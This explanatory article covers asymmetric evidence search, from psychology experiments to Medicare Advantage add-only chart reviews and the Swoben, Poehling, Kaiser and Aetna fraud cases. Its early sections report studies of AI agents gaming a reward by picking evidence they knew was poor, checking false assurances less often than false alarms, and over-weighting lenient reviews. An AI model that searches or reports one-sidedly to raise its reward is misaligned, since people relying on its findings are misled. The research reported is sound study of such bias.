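# Asymmetric evidence search by agents rewarded for favorable findings

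## What is asymmetric evidence search?

Asymmetric evidence search is the practice of searching for, checking or acting on evidence more readily when it raises the searcher's reward than when it lowers it. The searcher, called an agent, may be a person, a firm or an AI system, and it chooses which records to search, what to check and what to report. Its reward is whatever it receives for its results, such as a fee per finding or the score developers use to train an AI model. In the US Medicare Advantage program, for example, a health insurer's income rises with each diagnosis on a patient's record, so the insurer has good reason to look for diagnoses that doctors forgot to enter and much less reason to look for diagnoses that the records do not support.

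An agent can search this way without reporting anything false. *Cargo Cult Science* (Feynman, 1974) gives an example from advertising. A manufacturer claimed that its cooking oil did not soak through food. This was true, but it was equally true of every other oil at the right temperature, so the claim misled by implying that this brand was different.

AI systems that write research reports can mislead in a similar way. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied "deep research" agents, which issue queries, read documents and write up the results with citations. Checking the citations shows whether each source supports its sentence, but not whether the documents the agent read are representative of the ones it could have read. To measure this, the researchers score each document between −1 and +1 according to which side of a question it supports and how strongly.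 They compare the average score across the whole pool of available documents with the average for the documents the agent opened. A report can accurately reflect the opened documents and still take a position far from the pool's average.

### Looking, checking and acting

Asymmetry can enter while the agent looks for evidence, while it checks what it has found, or when it decides what to act on.

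Asymmetric search can take the form of stopping sooner when the evidence looks favorable. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, had 84 people watch televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt and judge whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Participants received a bonus if they were in the factory they had "invested" in, whatever they answered, and a separate payment for judging correctly. They could watch for as long as they liked. They stopped sooner when they concluded that they were in the factory they wanted, and they misjudged 31% of the unwanted factories compared with 25% of the wanted ones. Their answers affected only the accuracy payment, so wanting to be in one factory was enough to shorten the search. Chen and Heese (2021), in *Motivated Information Acquisition*, found the same stopping pattern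 when people could gain from a selfish choice. Their participants tended to keep looking when the evidence so far suggested that the selfish choice would harm others, and to stop when it suggested that the choice was harmless.

A preference does not always bias a search. In three studies of consumer choices, *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi, 2013) found no tendency to look for information favoring the preferred product before the purchase decision, but did find one afterwards. A search can also end too early when the searcher has no motive to end it. In *EchoSpec* (2026), documents repeating the same claim filled the top search results of AI agents. As the number of repeats rose from one to eight, the share of searches that reached the primary evidence fell from 53–72% to 20–31%.

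At the checking stage, the agent must decide whether to trust its result. Feynman's example is the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan published a value that was slightly too low because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later physicists who measured a much higher value looked for a reason why they might be wrong, and usually found one, while those whose values were close to Millikan's looked less hard. The accepted value therefore rose gradually over years instead of going straight to the correct number. *Internal replication of computational workflows in scientific research* (Benjamin-Chung, Colford and colleagues, 2020) describes the same habit in data analysis, where researchers check unexpected results thoroughly but can miss errors in expected ones.

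Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured uneven checking in language models that audit code for security flaws. The models read the code together with notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. False alarms described a safety check as missing when it was there, and false assurances described a missing check as present. The model deepseek-chat disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers and the false assurance in only 28%. When asked directly to verify each claim, however, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so most of the gap came from whether the model checked at all. Some of it may reflect difficulty, since refuting an assurance requires establishing that a check is absent rather than finding one. Another model, qwen-plus, disputed assurances somewhat more often than alarms. No reward favored either answer in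 this experiment, so uneven checking by itself is weak evidence that a reward is influencing a model.

An agent can look for and check evidence evenly but still act only on the evidence for one side. For example, an insurer's reviewer looking for missing diagnoses may come across an unsupported one and leave it on the list. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two AI agents that wrote research papers and put them through several automated reviewing tools. One tool returned a lenient acceptance, while the others were far more critical. Both agents gave the acceptance too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a small pilot, had language models pick out the relevant evidence in a story. Two adjacent sentences gave conflicting evidence, one suggesting a suspect's guilt and the other an alibi. The models selected the incriminating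 sentence in 25 of 37 runs and the alibi in none, though the incriminating sentence also contained more than one piece of information, which may explain part of the difference.

Asymmetry can enter at different stages, and a remedy for one stage may not fix another. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave AI agents a wrong hypothesis at the start of a search and recorded what they retrieved, opened and finally answered. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of searches that brought up any evidence against the favored answer fell by 55.5 percentage points. With Claude Haiku 4.5, that share did not fall, but accuracy dropped by 15.2 points. An instruction to search more widely would therefore address the problem with GPT-5.6 Luna but do little for Haiku.

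### Fabrication, confirmation bias and selective reporting

A fabricator reports things that are false, such as a diagnosis the patient never had or a source that does not exist, and anyone who checks each item will catch this. The same check finds nothing wrong with the items added by an agent that searched only for favorable findings, because the fault lies in what the agent never looked for. Any false entries on the list may have come from someone else. Even a reviewer who would never invent a diagnosis may feel comfortable leaving a wrong one unexamined. *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecture on the mental habits that distort research, describes a tendency to treat errors of omission as less culpable than errors of commission, even when the consequences are equally serious.

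Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for a belief one already holds. The classic demonstration is Peter Wason's 1960 number task, which *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted for language models. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. The six people whose first announced rule was correct had tried, on average, 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it. Among those whose first announcement was wrong, the figure was 0.24. The task offered no greater reward for one rule than for another, and participants chose their tests based on their own guesses.

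Searches driven by a belief and searches driven by a reward can look identical from the outside, but experiments can separate them by changing either the belief or the reward and holding the other fixed. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, changed the belief. Four AI agents received the same synthetic health records, in which an exposure raised the risk of a throat cancer. The exposure was labeled alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others. All four agents already considered alcohol the more likely cause. After running the correct analysis, which showed harm, Claude Opus 4.8 issued an average of 1.08 further commands when the exposure was labeled alcohol and 4.48 when it was labeled vaccination. When Yang built data in which the correct analysis showed no harm, three of the four agents instead did the extra work in the alcohol runs.

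In *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, Oikonomou and Raonic (2026) changed the goal instead. A fixed program judged whether a set of candidate equations could explain some simulated physical data. Three Claude models chose only which of twelve numerical summaries of the data the program received. Some summaries were so coarse that the program wrongly concluded that the true equation was not in the set. When told to be accurate, the models chose summaries that produced between 2 and 7 wrong verdicts in 180 cases. When told to maximize a score that rewarded decisive verdicts, and emphatic rejections most of all, they chose summaries that produced between 102 and 174.

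Mistaken belief does not explain this well, because Claude Opus 4.8 often used evidence it could recognize as poor. In separate prompts, it named one coarse summary as the least trustworthy in 188 of 216 cases. Among those 188, it selected that summary twice when the goal was accuracy and 175 times when the goal was to report missing physics. The experiment only partly represents evidence search, since the incentive was a sentence in a prompt, not a payment or a training signal, and the models chose among results that the researchers had already computed.

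The psychologist Kunda (1990) drew a related distinction between people's desire to be accurate and their desire to reach a particular conclusion. She argued that people can reach the conclusion they want only to the extent that they can construct a seemingly reasonable justification for it. A one-sided search helps them do this because it yields true and relevant evidence that all supports the same conclusion.

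Selective reporting happens later, when an agent has found evidence on both sides and withholds the evidence for one side. Feynman's rule against it was to decide in advance to publish a result whichever way it comes out. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) analyzes a version in economic theory, where an agent gathers evidence that nobody requested and then censors its reports to suit its own preferences. An investigator may be able to find the result that a selective report withheld, perhaps in a log file, and an agent that denies knowing of any counter-evidence is lying. After a one-way search, the agent may have no such result to withhold, in which case the denial is true. The two practices can overlap at the acting stage. The reviewer who notices an unsupported diagnosis and leaves it in place has acted asymmetrically, and has also reported selectively if the review is supposed to list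 everything the reviewer found.

### A list of 1,000 diagnoses

True findings can add up to a wrong total. Suppose a list holds 1,000 diagnoses, of which 900 are right and 100 are unsupported, meaning that the patients' medical records do not back them. Another 100 true diagnoses are missing, so the true total is also 1,000. The list has the right length by luck, but it has 200 errors.

Now an agent searches only for missing diagnoses. It finds 80 of the 100, correctly adds them and removes nothing. Errors fall from 200 to 120, so the list is more accurate entry by entry. But it now holds 1,080 diagnoses when the true total is 1,000, so anyone who pays by the number of diagnoses pays 8% too much. A two-way search that also removes 80 of the unsupported entries leaves 40 errors and brings the total back to 1,000.

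The reason is that the two kinds of error add up when one counts mistakes but cancel when one counts entries. With *T* for the true number of diagnoses, *U* for the unsupported entries on the list and *M* for the missing ones:

- errors = *U* + *M*
- total on the list = *T* + *U* − *M*

Adding a missing diagnosis to a list and removing an unsupported one each correct one error. But an agent whose reward rises with the number of diagnoses gains from the addition and loses from the removal.

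The outcome depends on the starting point. Suppose the list has only 20 unsupported entries, with 100 diagnoses missing as before. It holds 920 entries, 8% too few. The same add-only search finds 80 of the missing diagnoses and brings the list to 1,000, the correct total. A two-way search that catches 80% of each kind of error also removes 16 unsupported entries, which leaves fewer mistakes but a total of 984.

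| Errors at the start | Search | Total on the list | Errors left | Total against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unsupported, 100 missing | None | 1,000 | 200 | Correct |
| 100 unsupported, 100 missing | Add-only | 1,080 | 120 | 8% too high |
| 100 unsupported, 100 missing | Two-way | 1,000 | 40 | Correct |
| 20 unsupported, 100 missing | None | 920 | 120 | 8% too low |
| 20 unsupported, 100 missing | Add-only | 1,000 | 40 | Correct |
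| 20 unsupported, 100 missing | Two-way | 984 | 24 | 1.6% too low |

A one-sided search is therefore not always biased. Jhaveri and colleagues mention a similar caveat about Wason's task, that testing only examples that fit a guess can still show the guess is wrong if the true rule is narrower. For the list, an add-only search gives the right total when the number of unsupported entries equals the number of missing diagnoses the search failed to find, which is 20 in this case. The total is too high if there are more unsupported entries than that, and too low if there are fewer. The direction of the bias depends on the errors already in the list, and an agent that has looked only for omissions cannot work it out because it has not counted the unsupported entries.

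## How does add-only chart review work?

Medicare Advantage insurers work with a list much like the one in the last example, but the entries are worth real money. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In the traditional program, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Members can choose a private Medicare Advantage plan instead, and about 34.9 million people were in one in 2025, or 55% of those eligible. These figures come from *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly status report by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. The commission expects the plans to receive $615 billion in 2026.

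### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays the insurer a set amount each month for each member, however much care the member uses. If the amount were the same for everyone, insurers would lose money on sick people and have a reason to avoid them. CMS therefore pays more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs, a practice called risk adjustment.

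Doctors describe a patient's illnesses with standard diagnosis codes. CMS groups the codes that affect payment into condition categories, such as vascular disease or congestive heart failure, and gives each category a number that reflects its predicted cost. *Billions in Estimated Medicare Advantage Payments From Chart Reviews Raise Concerns* (2019) describes the calculation. It is a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the federal health department's watchdog.

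- risk score = numbers for age, sex and similar characteristics + numbers for each condition category
- payment = risk score × the plan's base rate

Diagnoses from one year determine payments in the next. A doctor must have documented each diagnosis in the medical record of a face-to-face visit during the earlier year. Recording the same condition twice earns nothing extra, and when a disease has several categories of severity, only the most severe one recorded counts. A new code therefore raises the insurer's payment only if it adds a category or moves the patient into a more severe one.

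In an example from MedPAC's *Report to the Congress* (2025), Medicare would have paid about $6,726 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with no recorded conditions. Recording diabetes without complications would have raised the payment by $1,284 to $8,010. If his record also showed vascular disease, the payment would have risen by another $3,620 to $11,630.

Higher scores also help an insurer attract customers. MedPAC imagines two plans with identical members who each cost $900 a month. Plan A's average risk score is 0.97, while Plan B's is 1.03 because it codes more diagnoses. Under the payment rules, Plan B can spend $52 a month per member on extra benefits, and Plan A only $15. An insurer that removed unsupported codes while its competitors only added missing ones would have less to spend on extra benefits.

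### One chart, step by step

Suppose the insurer of the same 80-year-old man has sent CMS a list that correctly includes his diabetes but contains two errors. It omits his vascular disease, which a doctor described in the notes of a visit but left off the claim, and it includes major depression, which no notes support. If the depression category is worth $3,400, the average among the 20 most common categories, the insurer will receive $11,410 for him. That is $220 less than the correct $11,630, because the two errors nearly cancel.

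The insurer first decides which charts to read. It can search past claims and prescriptions for signs of a condition that nobody has recorded. For example, a prescription for insulin probably means the patient has diabetes. MedPAC reports that some insurers and their vendors appear to use AI to pick the charts most likely to raise revenue. The search can therefore become one-sided before anyone opens a chart.

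The insurer then retrieves the man's records, and coders read them and list the diagnoses that the notes support. The coders may work for the insurer or an outside firm, and some firms use AI software to read the records. In this case, the coders list diabetes and vascular disease.

The insurer then compares the coders' list with the list of diagnoses it has already submitted. Diabetes is on both lists, so nothing changes. Vascular disease is only on the coders' list, so it is a possible addition. Depression is only on the submitted list, so it is a possible deletion, although the insurer should first check whether notes from another visit support it.

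In an add-only review, the insurer reports the vascular disease to CMS and leaves the depression diagnosis in place. The payment was almost right before the review, but it rises to $15,030, which is $3,400 (29%) too high, even though the only diagnosis the review added is true.

The depression code may stay on the list because the insurer notices the mismatch and does nothing, or because it never checks whether the chart supports the codes already listed. The second can happen if, for instance, the insurer asks coders only for diagnoses that are not yet on the list. MedPAC cites lawsuits, including *Poehling v. UnitedHealth*, that allege insurers used chart reviews to find new codes but not to verify old ones. Some of the suits also allege that the insurer knew the charts did not support codes it had submitted.

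### Linked and unlinked records

Insurers report added and deleted diagnoses to CMS in chart review records. A linked record can add or delete a diagnosis, and it identifies the earlier service record to which the diagnosis belongs, so CMS can see which visit is supposed to support it. An unlinked record can only add a diagnosis, and it doesn't identify a visit. The reporting system therefore makes adding a diagnosis easier than deleting one, because only a deletion requires the insurer to identify the record that contains the code.

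Unlinked records also weaken the rule about face-to-face visits. For most of these records, CMS uses the procedure code, which indicates the type of service, to judge whether a diagnosis is eligible. An insurer that does not know the procedure may enter a default code of its choice. The inspector general found default codes on 67% of the unlinked records for which the procedure code mattered.

CMS told the inspector general that mandatory linking would be extraordinarily burdensome for some insurers, and that some charts lack the information needed to identify the original record. But in more than a third of the contracts studied, insurers linked at least three-quarters of their chart reviews. CMS has since proposed to ignore diagnoses from unlinked records when it sets payments for 2027. The industry's main advocacy group, the Better Medicare Alliance (2026), supports the proposal but wants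 an exception for new members, whose earlier records plans often lack.

### How often do insurers add and remove diagnoses?

The inspector general examined the records that insurers submitted for 2016, which determined payments for 2017, for people who stayed in one plan all year. Insurers filed 40.6 million chart review records that added diagnoses eligible for payment and about 273,000 that deleted them, so 99.3% were additions. Most of the additions had no effect on payment, because an ordinary service record already showed the same diagnosis. Among the records that did affect payment, additions still outnumbered deletions by about 61 to 1.

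Diagnoses that appeared only on chart reviews raised payments by an estimated $6.9 billion, and deletions lowered them by $196.5 million, for a net gain of $6.7 billion. Unlinked records accounted for $2.7 billion of that. Insurers deleted no eligible diagnoses under nearly half of the contracts that gained from chart reviews. Under one contract, additions brought in $507.3 million and deletions cost $779,508.

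The dollar figures are less certain than the counts. For 2017, CMS took only 25% of each risk score from the database that the inspector general used. The other 75% came from an older database that does not mark which diagnoses came from chart reviews. The inspector general assumed that insurers had sent the same diagnoses to both databases, as CMS requires. CMS replied that the estimate seemed inaccurate. If insurers had sent the diagnoses only to the newer database, the net gain would have been $1.7 billion. The inspector general also did not check whether patients' medical records supported the added diagnoses.

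*Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers* (2025), from the health policy research organization KFF, counted people rather than records in a 20% sample of the 2022 data, weighted to represent 29 million members. Of these members, 62% had at least one chart review record. For 17% of all members, a chart review added a condition category that raised the payment and appeared on no other record. Just over 1% had a category removed. KFF left out cases in which an insurer replaced an entire visit record, so it may have missed some deletions.

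| Insurer | Members with a chart review record | Members who gained a paying category | Members who lost one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centene | 73% | 26% | Under 1% |
| UnitedHealth | 77% | 23% | Under 1% |
| CVS Health | 86% | 19% | Under 1% |
| Elevance Health | 82% | 19% | Under 1% |
| Humana | 34% | 9% | Under 1% |
| Kaiser Permanente | 27% | 4% | Just under 4% |
| All insurers | 62% | 17% | Just over 1% |

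Kaiser Permanente removed categories from almost as many members as it added them to, so a large insurer can come close to balance.

KFF also cites an estimate that chart reviews produced $24 billion in extra payments in 2023, which matches the figure in MedPAC's 2025 report. MedPAC's analysts searched the 2022 records for condition categories that appeared on a chart review but on no other record of a doctor or hospital visit that year. They found 9.0 million, or 27% of all the categories on chart reviews, in 5.8 million people. They estimated that $24 billion, about 6% of Medicare's payments to these plans, depended on chart reviews alone. An unknown part of that money paid for conditions that patients really had. The 2017 estimate of $6.7 billion came from a study with different methods, so comparing the two figures doesn't give a growth rate.

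### Kaiser and the late additions

Kaiser's nearly even figures do not rule out a one-sided search by other means. In January 2026, Kaiser affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations that they had submitted invalid diagnoses from 2009 to 2018 (Department of Justice, *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, 2026). No court has determined that Kaiser was liable.

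According to the government, Kaiser searched patients' medical histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted for payment, then sent queries urging their doctors to add those diagnoses to the notes of past visits. Doctors often made these additions months after the visit, and sometimes more than a year later. CMS rules require a diagnosis to relate to what happened at the visit, but the government alleged that in many cases the added diagnosis had nothing to do with it.

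The government also alleged that Kaiser gave individual doctors and facilities goals for making these additions, singled out those that fell short and tied bonuses to meeting the goals. Kaiser's own doctors raised concerns, and its compliance office identified the problem in audits, but the government alleged that Kaiser ignored these warnings.

In an ordinary chart review, the insurer searches a record it cannot alter, whereas a late addition changes the record itself. Anyone who later compares the code with the chart will find the diagnosis there, and can detect the problem only by asking when the doctor wrote it and whether it affected the patient's care that day. If the doctor then reports the diagnosis in the usual way, it also won't appear as a chart review addition in data like KFF's.

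### Software and AI at UnitedHealth

Also in January 2026, the majority staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee published a report on how UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, finds diagnoses. The staff worked from more than 50,000 pages of company documents, including training materials, software documentation and audit tools, according to *Grassley Report Details UnitedHealth’s Record of Appearing to Game the Medicare Advantage*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office. The staff described a "robust" workforce that uses artificial intelligence to capture diagnoses, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Used ‘Aggressive’ Medicare Strategy* (2026). The financial news site Finviz reported that the company used AI and data-mining tools to search medical records for new conditions.

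The company's data also help it spot openings in the coding rules. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, gives two examples from the report: diagnoses that a provider can make based on probability instead of a test, and diagnoses that a provider can add because the patient has a related one. Grassley's office notes that UnitedHealth sells its insights to other insurers, so its methods can spread quickly through the industry.

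UnitedHealth's software can automatically fill in a diagnosis of alcohol dependence. Grassley's office warns that if the provider does not replace it with a more suitable one, the diagnosis may stay with the patient permanently, because company guidance tells providers to record a history of dependence as "alcohol dependence, in remission." Removing a mistaken diagnosis takes effort that earns the insurer nothing.

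The Senate staff did not accuse UnitedHealth of wrongdoing. They wrote that much of the heavy coding by well-resourced insurers is "likely clinically appropriate," as quoted in *UnitedHealth Group used ‘aggressive strategies’ to maximize MA payments*, an article from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists. UnitedHealth responded that it follows Medicare's rules and has performed well in audits of its diagnoses. Software that can match a doctor's notes to missing codes could in principle also flag codes that no notes support, so using AI does not by itself make a review one-sided.

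### Do additions just make the record complete?

Insurers argue that chart reviews correct omissions. *What the Inspector General Report on Chart Reviews in Medicare Advantage Says* (McCoy, 2019), a post for the Better Medicare Alliance, gives the example of a patient with diabetes and heart disease who visits a cardiologist. The cardiologist may leave the diabetes off the form because the visit was about something else, and a chart review can add it. The alliance also says that reviewers may confirm, add or remove diagnoses, and that plans also use the reviews to find patients who aren't getting the care they need.

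McCoy points out that the inspector general did not check the added diagnoses, but also describes the whole study as "limited to a small number of beneficiaries." The inspector general used those words only for 4,616 people who had unlinked chart reviews and no record of any service that year. The count of additions covered about 6.5 million people.

Doctors do leave diagnoses out, and those in traditional Medicare gain little from listing every condition because it mostly pays them by procedure. To test how often this happens, MedPAC took 52 chronic conditions that should persist from year to year and checked whether patients who had the code in 2022 had it again in 2023. Codes disappeared in both traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage. They disappeared more often in traditional Medicare for 35 of the conditions, but for most conditions the two programs were within five percentage points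 of each other. MedPAC concluded that incomplete coding is "somewhat more common" in traditional Medicare. The test could not detect conditions that nobody had ever recorded, and it did not measure how many codes were wrong.

If missing diagnoses are common and unsupported codes are rare, even a fair search will produce far more additions than deletions. Suppose two insurers each add 99 diagnoses and delete one. Both started with 198 missing diagnoses and found half of them. The first had only two unsupported codes and found one, so one remains. The second had 100 unsupported codes but hardly looked for them and found only one, so 99 remain. Both insurers have the same ratio of additions to deletions, so distinguishing them requires checking the submitted codes against the charts.

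Some evidence suggests that unsupported codes were not rare. The inspector general's study cites a CMS estimate that Medicare overpaid plans by $40 billion from 2013 through 2016 because of diagnoses that medical records did not support. That is about $10 billion a year, roughly fifty times the $0.2 billion or so by which deletions through chart reviews reduced the payments for 2017. The comparison is rough because the years differ, insurers can delete codes in other ways, and they did not review every member's chart. But the size of the gap suggests that chart reviews were removing only a small share of the unsupported codes.

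Some added diagnoses also look implausible in aggregate. The Wall Street Journal found that UnitedHealth members were about 15 times as likely as the average patient in traditional Medicare to have a diagnosis of diabetic cataracts, a relatively rare disease. Insurers themselves had added most of the diabetic cataract diagnoses across Medicare Advantage. Eye doctors told the newspaper that such a high rate was not believable. UnitedHealth called the analysis "inaccurate and biased."

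Completeness would cause another problem even if every added diagnosis were true. CMS sets the payment for each condition using data from traditional Medicare, where doctors leave many diagnoses out. Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare cost $7,000 each, and 20 of them have a condition that costs another $3,000. The total is $760,000. If doctors record the condition for only 10 of the 20, the other 10 are counted as not having it, which raises the average cost of that group. CMS would then calculate a base payment of about $7,333 and an extra $2,667 for the condition, which together reproduce the correct total.

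Now suppose an insurer enrolls 100 identical people and finds all 20 cases. CMS pays it about $786,667, or 3.5% more than these people would cost in traditional Medicare. The base payment already covers the 10 cases that doctors usually miss, so CMS pays for them twice. MedPAC therefore counts all extra coding as a source of higher payments, whether or not the diagnoses are accurate.

The size of the effect is in dispute. MedPAC projects that more intensive coding will add $22 billion to payments in 2026, even after CMS cuts every plan's risk scores by 5.9% to try to offset it. A March 2026 memo from the Better Medicare Alliance cites a CMS analysis that puts the coding difference at 1.5–2%, where MedPAC had estimated 10%. The CMS cut is the same for all plans, however hard they searched. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, so those plans lost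 money because other insurers had added more.

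## Are insurers obliged to look for errors in both directions?

Medicare pays insurers only for diagnoses that patients' medical records support, so an insurer may not knowingly keep money for an unsupported diagnosis. Whether the insurer must look for unsupported diagnoses is less clear. Courts have addressed this question mainly under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government. Private whistleblowers can sue under it on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered.

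### Swoben: when a review is designed not to find errors

Medicare Advantage insurers must certify every year that the data they send to CMS is "accurate, complete, and truthful." Whistleblower James Swoben sued several companies, including United Healthcare and Aetna, over these certifications. He alleged that they had designed their reviews of old medical records to avoid identifying wrong codes, and had then certified the data anyway.

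A trial court dismissed the complaint and refused to let Swoben rewrite it, partly because it thought a new version would fail too. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision. According to the court's summary, reproduced in Justia's *United States v. United Healthcare Insurance Co* (2016), Swoben's theory was legally valid: insurers' certifications could be false if the insurers had designed their reviews not to reveal wrong codes.

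An insurer certifies the data only to its "best knowledge, information, and belief." Under the theory the court accepted, a company can lose the protection of that wording if it deliberately keeps itself from learning about errors.

The court was judging allegations, however, before anyone had presented evidence. It found the allegations against United Healthcare and one other company detailed enough to proceed. Those against Aetna and two others were too vague, though Swoben could try again. The court also said that one-sided reviews do not always make a certification false.

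### Poehling: 28 million codes and no charts

In *Poehling v. UnitedHealth*, the dispute moved from allegations to evidence. Benjamin Poehling, a former UnitedHealth employee, filed the case in 2011, and the Department of Justice took it over in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth Wins Ruling Over $2B in Alleged Medicare Advantage Overpayments*. By the time the two sides asked for a ruling without a trial, the government was relying on a different part of the False Claims Act from the one in Swoben. That part makes a company liable if it "knowingly and improperly avoids" an obligation to pay the government. Lawyers call this a reverse false claim, because the company keeps money it owes instead of asking for money it isn't due.

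The court had appointed Suzanne Segal, a retired judge, as special master to handle part of the case and make recommendations to the judge. In *Special Master's Report and Recommendation Regarding Motion for Summary Judgment*, Segal (2025) advised the judge to rule for UnitedHealth.

The government listed 27,937,651 diagnosis codes that it considered unsupported. Doctors had reported these codes, and UnitedHealth had passed them on to CMS. UnitedHealth's coders later read the charts and did not list them, but the company did not delete them. Most did not affect payment. The government's expert, Craig Garthwaite, identified 1.97 million that did, and calculated that deleting them would have reduced payments to UnitedHealth by about $2.1 billion.

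The government argued that insurers must make good-faith efforts to submit supported codes, and that an insurer that chooses to audit its data must do so honestly and correct the errors it finds. It did not argue that insurers must audit every code. It considered UnitedHealth's chart review such an audit. The coders were certified and trained, and their instructions were to list every diagnosis the chart supported. Many charts were read twice. UnitedHealth relied on the coders' lists to claim more money, so the government argued that it could not ignore them when they cast doubt on codes it had already submitted.

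UnitedHealth replied that its coders had never checked the doctors' codes and could not have confirmed or rejected them, because they generally worked "blind," without knowing which codes the doctors had reported. The company also pointed out that doctors certify the codes they submit, and that the government's own coding expert had accepted several innocent reasons why a coder might not list a diagnosis that is in the chart. Pages could be missing, the handwriting could be hard to read, or the coder could be short of time, be unfamiliar with the doctor's specialty, or simply overlook something.

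UnitedHealth's main argument was that the government had not compared any disputed code with a chart. Garthwaite had assumed that every code the coders did not list was unsupported, and had offered no opinion on how many actually were unsupported. Segal agreed that this left the government without evidence of any overpayment.

The government blamed UnitedHealth for withholding the charts. Segal found that the company had offered to hand over about 21 million of them, which would have taken eight months, and that the government had declined, apparently because there were so many. The government wanted UnitedHealth to work out which codes the charts supported. Segal refused to shift that burden to the company and wrote that the government had never explained why it did not review even a sample.

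The government could have estimated the share of unsupported codes to within about five percentage points by checking a random sample of 400 of the 1.97 million codes against patients' records. At a hearing in January 2025, it instead proposed to rely on testimony from UnitedHealth's coders, but it had never questioned them under oath or named them as witnesses.

Segal also found some evidence against the government's assumption. In audits of certain UnitedHealth contracts, CMS had happened to check about 6,500 of the disputed codes, and its coders found support for about 89% of them. The government objected that 6,500 was a tiny part of 28 million. That objection is weak, because an estimate's precision depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. A random sample of 6,500 would be accurate to within about one percentage point. A better objection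 is that these codes were not a random sample, since they came only from the contracts and years that CMS had audited.

The audits also helped the government more than either side acknowledged. The auditors found support for 89% of the codes but not for the other 11%, or roughly 700 codes. Segal wrote that the government had not shown a single case in which a medical record failed to support a code. But the government had dismissed the audits as irrelevant, so it could not easily cite those 700. If the same 11% applied to the codes that affected payment, and they were worth the average amount, the overpayment would be about $230 million, far less than $2.1 billion.

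### Did UnitedHealth hide anything?

Segal gave a separate reason for ruling against the government. She concluded that even if UnitedHealth had been overpaid, it had not deceived anyone. She read the False Claims Act as a law against fraud, which a company violates by keeping an overpayment only if it also acts to stop the government from finding out.

UnitedHealth had told CMS what it was doing. In April 2014, it met the agency's leaders to discuss a proposed rule, later abandoned, that would have required reviews to look for errors in both directions. In a June 2015 email, it told CMS that it had ended a process that checked some records to verify submitted diagnoses and deleted the wrong ones, but that it still deleted codes that its own chart reviews had added and that later proved unsupported. It made similar disclosures in a 2016 email and in its bids. CMS never endorsed the practice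 but continued to pay the company.

Segal concluded that the practice was not "material," meaning it did not matter enough to affect whether CMS paid. The government argued that materiality was irrelevant because the False Claims Act mentions it in the clause about false records but not in the clause about avoiding an obligation. Some trial courts had read the law the same way.

An earlier decision, *Kane v. Healthfirst* (2015), supported a broader duty. In that case, a trial court in New York held that a company "avoids" an obligation if it learns of a possible overpayment, has a legal duty to deal with it, and does nothing. The decision did not bind Segal, who thought it ignored the word "improperly" and noted that it came before a 2016 Supreme Court ruling that emphasized the law's roots in fraud.

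On Segal's reading, an insurer that searches for errors in only one direction is safer if it does so openly. That makes sense if the law is meant to punish deception. But disclosure doesn't correct the payments, and an agency may keep paying even if it objects to the practice. CMS must keep a program with millions of members running, and cutting off payment is a drastic way to object to an insurer's review process.

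Segal distinguished the Swoben theory without rejecting it, because Swoben had alleged false certifications and the Ninth Circuit had considered only whether his allegations were sufficient. An insurer could therefore win a case like Poehling but lose one in which the government proved that the insurer had designed its reviews to miss errors and then certified the data.

### What has the judge decided?

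Segal's report is only a recommendation, and in April 2025 the Department of Justice asked the district judge, Fernando Olguin, to reject it. The government cannot strengthen its case by reviewing charts now, because Olguin had ordered that he would consider only evidence the parties had presented to Segal. *DOJ Gets Extension to Respond to Recommendation in UnitedHealth Risk Adjustment Case* (Kelly, 2025) gives July 7, 2026 as the proposed trial date if the case survived.

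Olguin held a hearing on November 19, 2025. Two months later he still had not ruled, according to *Medicare Advantage Under the Microscope* (2026), a review of recent cases by the law firm Mintz. Mintz called the delay "peculiar" because judges often adopt such recommendations promptly. UnitedHealth Group's (2026) financial report for the quarter ending March 31 mentions the government's motion but no decision. There appear to be no news reports of a ruling since.

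### The Aetna settlement

Cases of this kind continued after Segal's recommendation. In March 2026 Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle two sets of allegations, according to the Department of Justice's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. No court has found Aetna liable.

The larger part, $106.2 million, concerned chart reviews for payments in 2015. The government alleged that Aetna paid coders to list every condition that the charts supported, then used the lists to submit additional codes. The lists omitted some codes that doctors had already reported, and Aetna left those codes in place. The government said Aetna used the results to seek more money but ignored them when they indicated an overpayment.

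The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Aetna contains a more careful version, alleging that Aetna did not "investigate or withdraw" all of the unsubstantiated codes. This wording would allow an insurer to investigate a doubtful code and keep it if the chart supports it. Aetna denied the allegations. The agreement counts $53.1 million as restitution, exactly half of the payment for this part. Mintz describes such doubling as standard in False Claims Act settlements.

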